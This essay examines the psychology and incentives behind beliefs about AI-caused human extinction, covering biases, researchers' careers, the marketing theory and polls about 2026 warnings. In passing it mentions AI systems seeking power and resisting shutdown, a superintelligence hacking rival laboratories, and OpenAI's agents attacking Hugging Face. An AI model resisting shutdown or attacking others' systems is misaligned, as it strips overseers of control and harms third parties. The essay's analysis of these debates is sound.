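Some well-established biases make disasters seem more likely than they are. One is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. People made this mistake when they answered Tversky and Kahneman's question about floods and earthquakes, and they make it even with money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The students would win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, yet 65% chose it, apparently because it looked more like what a mostly green die would produce.

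Stories about AI can mislead people in the same way. A scenario in which an AI bribes a laboratory worker to release a particular virus may sound more convincing than the statement that an AI kills everyone, though it must be less probable. "In forecasting, every added detail is an extra burden," Yudkowsky writes. He applies this to reassurance too, since an explanation that all will be well because five safeguards will work is also a detailed story.

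People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things are all true, so a reader who finds each of the six premises convincing may feel nearly as sure of the conclusion. The opposite error is to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things happens, which would lead people to underrate a danger that could arise in many separate ways.

People who are nearly certain are generally right less often than they expect. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, though they should have been right 99% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were right 90% of the time. This is a reason to doubt anyone who puts the probability of extinction at 99% on judgment alone, and equally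 anyone who puts it at 0.01%.

Strong fear can also make people neglect probability. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at 99%. Someone frightened enough could react to a 10% risk as if it were 90%. But the study measured what people would pay, not what they believed, and nobody in it confused 1% with 99%. It may therefore explain the alarm that followed Coxon's post better than it explains sincere belief that extinction is nearly certain.

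Experiments on beliefs about AI suggest that vividness alone has a limited effect. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had only small effects, and Field's warnings barely raised AI experts' concern, even though one warning described a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. Participants in both studies read for a few minutes. Years of watching films about AI, or months in a group that discusses little besides its dangers, could have a larger effect.

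### Why the cause of a belief doesn't settle its truth

People on either side can use a list of biases this long to explain away the other's views. *Why They Disagree* records speakers who attribute calm about AI to denial and to complacency caused by the absence of past catastrophes. It also records one who attributes the fear of extinction to the status anxiety of prominent men in science. Such explanations don't show that a belief is false, because if they did, they would refute both the belief that AI is likely to kill everyone and the belief that it is unlikely to.

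The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Suppose a nervous passenger says that the aircraft's engine sounds wrong. Her fear of flying may fully explain why she thinks so, but a mechanic still has to look at the engine. Yudkowsky likewise advises looking for factual errors in claims about extinction first, because if there are none, the psychology doesn't matter. He also warns that every true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will seem to fit at least one known bias.

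The cause of a belief does affect how much weight other people should give it. If the passenger says the engine sounds wrong on every flight, the mechanic learns nothing when she says it again. Similarly, if people would instinctively reject the argument for extinction whether or not it was sound, their disbelief is not evidence against it. But the campaigners are wrong to treat that disbelief as evidence for the argument. Proving that all disbelief was instinctive would remove one reason to doubt the claim, the fact that so many people reject it. Someone would still have to show that each of the six premises is true.

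Knowing about biases can make people reason worse. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that politically knowledgeable students were more likely than others to favour arguments for their own side, because they could raise more objections to opposing arguments. Yudkowsky says that people who learn about a bias and look for it only in their opponents become slower to change their minds.

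### Telling avoidance from reasoned doubt

An experiment could separate the two by changing how threatening the conclusion is while keeping the argument the same. Half the participants would read the case that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. The other half would read the same case about a distant planet whose inhabitants resemble us and are building the same machine in the same way. Both groups would then estimate the chance of extinction if the machine is completed.

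People who doubt the argument because of its reasoning should give similar estimates for both planets, since a weak premise is equally weak on each. People who are avoiding the conclusion should give a lower estimate for Earth. Pride in human ingenuity might also lower the estimate for Earth, so the quality of the argument would have to vary too. Half of each group would read a version with an obvious gap, such as no explanation of why the machine would have harmful goals. People who are weighing the argument should give lower estimates for both planets when they read the faulty version. People who are avoiding the conclusion should notice the gap when the victims are strangers, but reject both versions about as firmly when they would be among the victims themselves.

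Answers to such questions vary widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points in the studies by Coleman and colleagues. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups requires about

16 × 25² ÷ *d*²

people in each. For a difference of five points that is 400, or 1,600 for all four versions, well within the reach of an online study. The participants would have to be people who had agreed to a survey on some neutral topic. If the invitation mentioned extinction, those most inclined to avoid the subject would decline.

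## Reasons that lie in careers, groups and trust

At a White House press conference in 2023, a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't help laughing. People learn from moments like this which fears are respectable. Their jobs, colleagues and political side can also affect what they find believable and what they are willing to say.

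### What researchers felt able to say

In *Facing AI extinction*, David Krueger, who had spent ten years in AI research, asks why more experts weren't speaking up about the risk. When he entered the field, he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. He came to think their main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers worked on narrower tasks, such as self-driving cars, and had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

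Field's survey supports that last point, since about 63% of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. (A podcast episode, The Right Questions' *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026), repeats the mistake in Field's abstract, so it overstates their ignorance.) The part about hype fits today's researchers less well. The median respondent to ESPAI in 2023 had spent five years in their area, so they had started around 2018, well after the deep-learning boom began, and had never lived through a failed wave. They may have picked up the attitude from their supervisors, but about half of ESPAI's latest respondents were not dismissive and gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. Krueger's account explains the silence of 2012 better than it explains why researchers now reject a 95% chance of extinction.

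The norm has also changed. Axios reports that by 2026 leading researchers routinely debated the odds of human extinction. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes an open letter in which more than 1,250 researchers and executives, many of them at the leading companies, asked for the means to slow AI development. The letter warns, in mild language, that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". A researcher can now publicly put the odds of extinction at 10% without embarrassment, but one who privately believes they are 95% may still feel some pressure to give a lower number. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, employees also told Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, that their companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

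Money may also influence belief, since people don't like to think that the work they are paid for endangers their children. If it had a large effect, researchers in industry should be much less worried than those in academia. In the 2023 ESPAI, both groups had medians of at least 5%. This is some evidence against a large effect, though one median could still be higher than the other.

Companies can also end up with unusually optimistic staff because of who joins, without anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that some people in 2015 feared that aligning a superintelligence would be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of them founded OpenAI. Hiring can have a similar effect. According to The State of AI, Anthropic screens applicants for commitment to its mission and now asks them about the possibility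 that its stock becomes worthless. This probably keeps out people who only want money, and it may also keep out people who think nobody should build the technology.

### What executives say in private

Coxon alleged that people inside the companies are more afraid than they appear from outside. In his resignation thread, which Zeteo reproduces, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, agreed. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that many researchers "believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet".

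Turner's support adds testimony from someone who shares Coxon's alarm, but company documents would be better evidence. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic planned to warn investors, in its first public sale of shares, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so such a warning is stronger evidence than a remark to a colleague. But lawyers also list remote dangers in these documents as a precaution, and the reported warning gives no probability. The warning is also public, as is the statement on extinction risk that the heads of three leading companies signed in 2023. Executives have not hidden that the risk exists, though they could still be understating its size.

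An anonymous survey of employees would help settle the matter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to speak out, has already asked staff at frontier companies about the barriers they face, as The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes. AIWI has also opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. Employees who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the results may overstate how worried staff are overall.

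The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed many people in the industry off the record. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, some of them think there is a chance that their technology will kill everyone. Coxon says that AI "could" do so. If these reports are accurate, people in the industry are more afraid in private than their public statements suggest, but they still consider extinction possible rather than almost certain.

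### "If they believed it, they would quit"

Many outsiders conclude that AI researchers don't sincerely fear extinction, because the researchers keep working on AI. They assume that people who believe their work will kill everyone stop doing it. The argument is logically valid, but that premise is much more plausible for a researcher who thinks the risk is 95% than for one who thinks it is 10%.

Suppose a safety researcher thinks the risk of extinction is 10%, and that her leaving would raise it to 10.01%. By her estimate, her work saves 800,000 lives in expectation, which is 0.01% of eight billion. She may be wrong about her influence, but staying in her job is consistent with her fear of extinction.

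Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives roughly this answer. He is one of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whose video interviews Palisade Research published in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the risks. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 after finding it harder to shape the technology's direction. Her departure fits the same reasoning, because people who stay in order to have influence no longer have that reason to stay once they lose it.

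Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists three reasons why AI companies keep building AI. They think that the benefits outweigh the risks and that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they expect a rival to build it if they stop. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company.

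Greater fear of AI can be a reason to work harder on building it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes on his blog that many researchers expect the first true superintelligence to stop all other AI research, by hacking the other laboratories if necessary. Someone who expects this, and who trusts her employer more than its competitors, will want her employer to build it first. This argument is also very convenient for anyone with a well-paid job at an AI company. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of them, says that the companies exaggerate how far they are trapped in a race, and that they could stop unilaterally.

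The interviews are a poor guide to what most employees think. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. It recorded 22 interviews and had released 12. Palisade also has its own position, since its stated mission is to help people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". One interviewee is its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and says that AI development needs real government oversight. Most importantly, safety researchers can most easily explain why they stay. An engineer whose job is to make models more capable can't give Nanda's answer, and the interviews reveal little about what such an engineer would say.

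Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain more than Nanda does, because they think the danger is far greater. They begin with the cynical explanation that an engineer may expect everyone to die whether or not she takes part, and prefer to be rich in the meantime. They think this overstates the role of incentives, although Elon Musk has described similar reasoning, saying he decided that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch.

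The two writers put more weight on habit. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. A 10% risk is 10,000 times higher, yet AI researchers have become used to discussing such figures casually. Founders are also temperamentally optimistic, and a first-time bridge builder who promised only a 20% chance of delays would convince nobody. The writers also suspect that many people in the industry accept the argument without feeling it. They use the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" to describe the absence of grief or horror in someone who predicts the end of the world.

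They present much of this as guesswork, and it would be hard to refute. If a researcher calmly puts the risk of extinction at 20%, they can say that she has grown used to the risk or that she doesn't really believe the figure. A simpler possibility is that she does believe it and thinks the potential benefits justify the risk. A few people would not see extinction as a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Sun doesn't think such views are common at the companies.

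That researchers stay in their jobs is therefore weak evidence against a sincere belief in a 10% risk. It is better evidence that they don't think extinction is nearly certain, which most of them never claimed. Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about half, now works at a nonprofit. There are exceptions, such as Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70%.

### Who gains from fear

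Many people also suspect that extinction talk is marketing. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* points out that telling people a product could destroy the world is an effective way to advertise its power. It also quotes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who says in her Palisade interview that people should distrust her because the company pays her.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, argues in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that several groups can gain from fear of AI. He sought out people who worried about extinction and found their arguments vague. They amounted to "it could happen", which he says he can no more disprove than the idea that radio signals from Earth will lead aliens to destroy us. He accepts that many of the worried are sincere, but says that speakers can earn fees from the fear, nonprofits can raise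 money from it, and politicians can attract donations by acting tough on technology companies. Ng is most concerned about lobbyists for large companies, some of which would prefer not to compete with open-source software that anyone can use and modify. If they persuade governments to require licences for large models, small developers will suffer most.

Ng has a financial interest too. His evidence that fear is putting students off AI comes from courses by Kira Learning, a company in which his AI Fund has invested, and regulation could reduce the value of such investments. Jensen Huang, who also plays down the danger, runs the chipmaker Nvidia. On the other side, MIRI depends on donations, and its leaders have a book to sell. Nearly everyone who speaks on the subject gains something from their position, so motive alone gives little reason to favour either side.

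The marketing theory also doesn't explain why academics with no product to sell give high estimates, or why Coxon and Turner issued their warnings after leaving. Osterhout (2026) reports in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that some people called even Coxon's resignation a marketing ploy. The political scientist Ian Bremmer objected instead that Coxon had reached "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job", presumably meaning his time at Anthropic. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't answer Bremmer's objection, which is about his expertise.

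The theory explains the near-certainty claim least well. A company might gain from hinting that its product is dangerously powerful, but it is unlikely to gain from telling customers that the next version will almost certainly kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban superintelligence for everyone, which would hurt the largest companies most. Ng could still be right about licences, because companies can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using laws against Sunday alcohol sales as his example. Baptists supported the laws on principle, while bootleggers supported them because the laws increased bootleg sales.

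In POLITICO's September 2026 poll, about half of the American respondents thought the warnings from AI companies were sincere, while 26% suspected they were a marketing strategy, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Only 17% said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. So at least roughly a third of respondents believed the warnings were sincere but didn't think destruction was almost certain, and distrust can't be the reason for their view.

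The pattern seems to hold elsewhere. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, reports that respondents in all six countries were more likely to call the warnings sincere than marketing. Yet an average of only 12% across those countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity (Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*).

### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

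Some critics reject extinction talk because they think it distracts from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such narratives "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. The article replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

Even if the critics were right about attention, that would be a reason to talk less about extinction, not to think it unlikely. Their charge is a claim about how people react, which Hoes and Gilardi designed their headline experiments to test. The three experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May (half of them British), and 4,800 Americans in June.

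One group read headlines about extinction, other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. If the distraction charge is correct, people who read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. Hoes and Gilardi measured three such ratings and repeated all of them in the third experiment.

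| Rating of present harms | Scale | Effect in first or second experiment | Effect in third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (second), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | −0.42 (second), just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

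The correction again accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Only one of the six effects points towards distraction, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The reported figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect in that experiment. This rules out a drop as large as 0.42 among Americans, but not a very small one. Unlike the second experiment, the third had no British participants, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible.

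*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called extinction talk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she had no obvious wish to defend it. In the third experiment, participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential catastrophes than present harms, and less likely to cause them. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about the same, which looks like another case of scope insensitivity.

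Participants using a rating scale can give every danger a high score, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. Comparing grants and parliamentary debates before and after the warnings of September 2026 would more directly test whether funding and political attention shift.

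Those warnings don't seem to have displaced other worries, at least among the public. At the end of that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

### Who says it, and how high the number is

People also judge a claim by what they associate with it. The published version of *Big bang, low bar* cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The comparison may put people off without giving them a reason to think any particular premise is false.

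Political association could have the same effect, but so far it seems to affect opinions about policy more than belief in extinction. In the POLITICO poll, Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to see the warnings as marketing, and fewer of them wanted a pause (44% compared with 58%). The same share of each group, 17%, thought destruction almost certain (The Blaze). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times).

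AI risk is not yet a partisan issue. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same event on AI in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In one poll, 63% of Republican voters supported a bill from Sanders and another progressive to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, though some may not have known who proposed it. The issue could quickly become partisan if voters follow their leaders, since Trump has called the warnings a "HOAX".

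Campaigners have tested which themes motivate people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and existential risk came last of six themes. The results suggest what might get people to sign a petition, but they do not show what people believe. A voter could think extinction quite likely and still find a message about her child more moving. The method also only compares the messages with one another, so those about existential risk may still have had some effect.

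Experiments that keep the argument the same and vary the speaker, or that tell one group the chance of extinction is 95% and another that it is 10%, are hard to find, if any exist. The closest evidence comes from older research on persuasion. In 1963 Elliot Aronson and colleagues asked students to judge some lines of poetry and then showed them a different opinion. Students who were told the opinion came from the poet T. S. Eliot changed their minds more the further it was from their own. When they were told it came from an unknown student, the most extreme opinion had less effect than a moderately different one. By analogy, a claim of 95% might persuade people more than a claim of 10% if they trust the speaker, but less if the speaker is a stranger.

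A speaker who gives a very high estimate of the risk could lose a great deal of credibility and still move people further than one who gives a lower estimate. Suppose a listener thinks the risk is 2%, and gives 20% of the weight to a speaker who says 10%. Her new estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 3.6%. A speaker who says 95% would move her just as far with a weight of only 1.7%. On this simple model, the higher figure persuades her less only if she gives the speaker less than about a twelfth of the weight. That is quite possible, since some listeners will decide that anyone who says 95% is a crank and stop listening.

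Yudkowsky had been predicting disaster for years before September 2026, when Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%. Coxon's and Hubinger's statements reached a far larger audience, and campaigners soon took up Hubinger's lower figure. Didier Coeurnelle, who coordinates PauseAI in Belgium, said that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding. But Coxon and Hubinger were also company insiders, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, only two months earlier. Because the figure, the speakers and the news had all changed at once, we can't tell which of them drew the larger audience.
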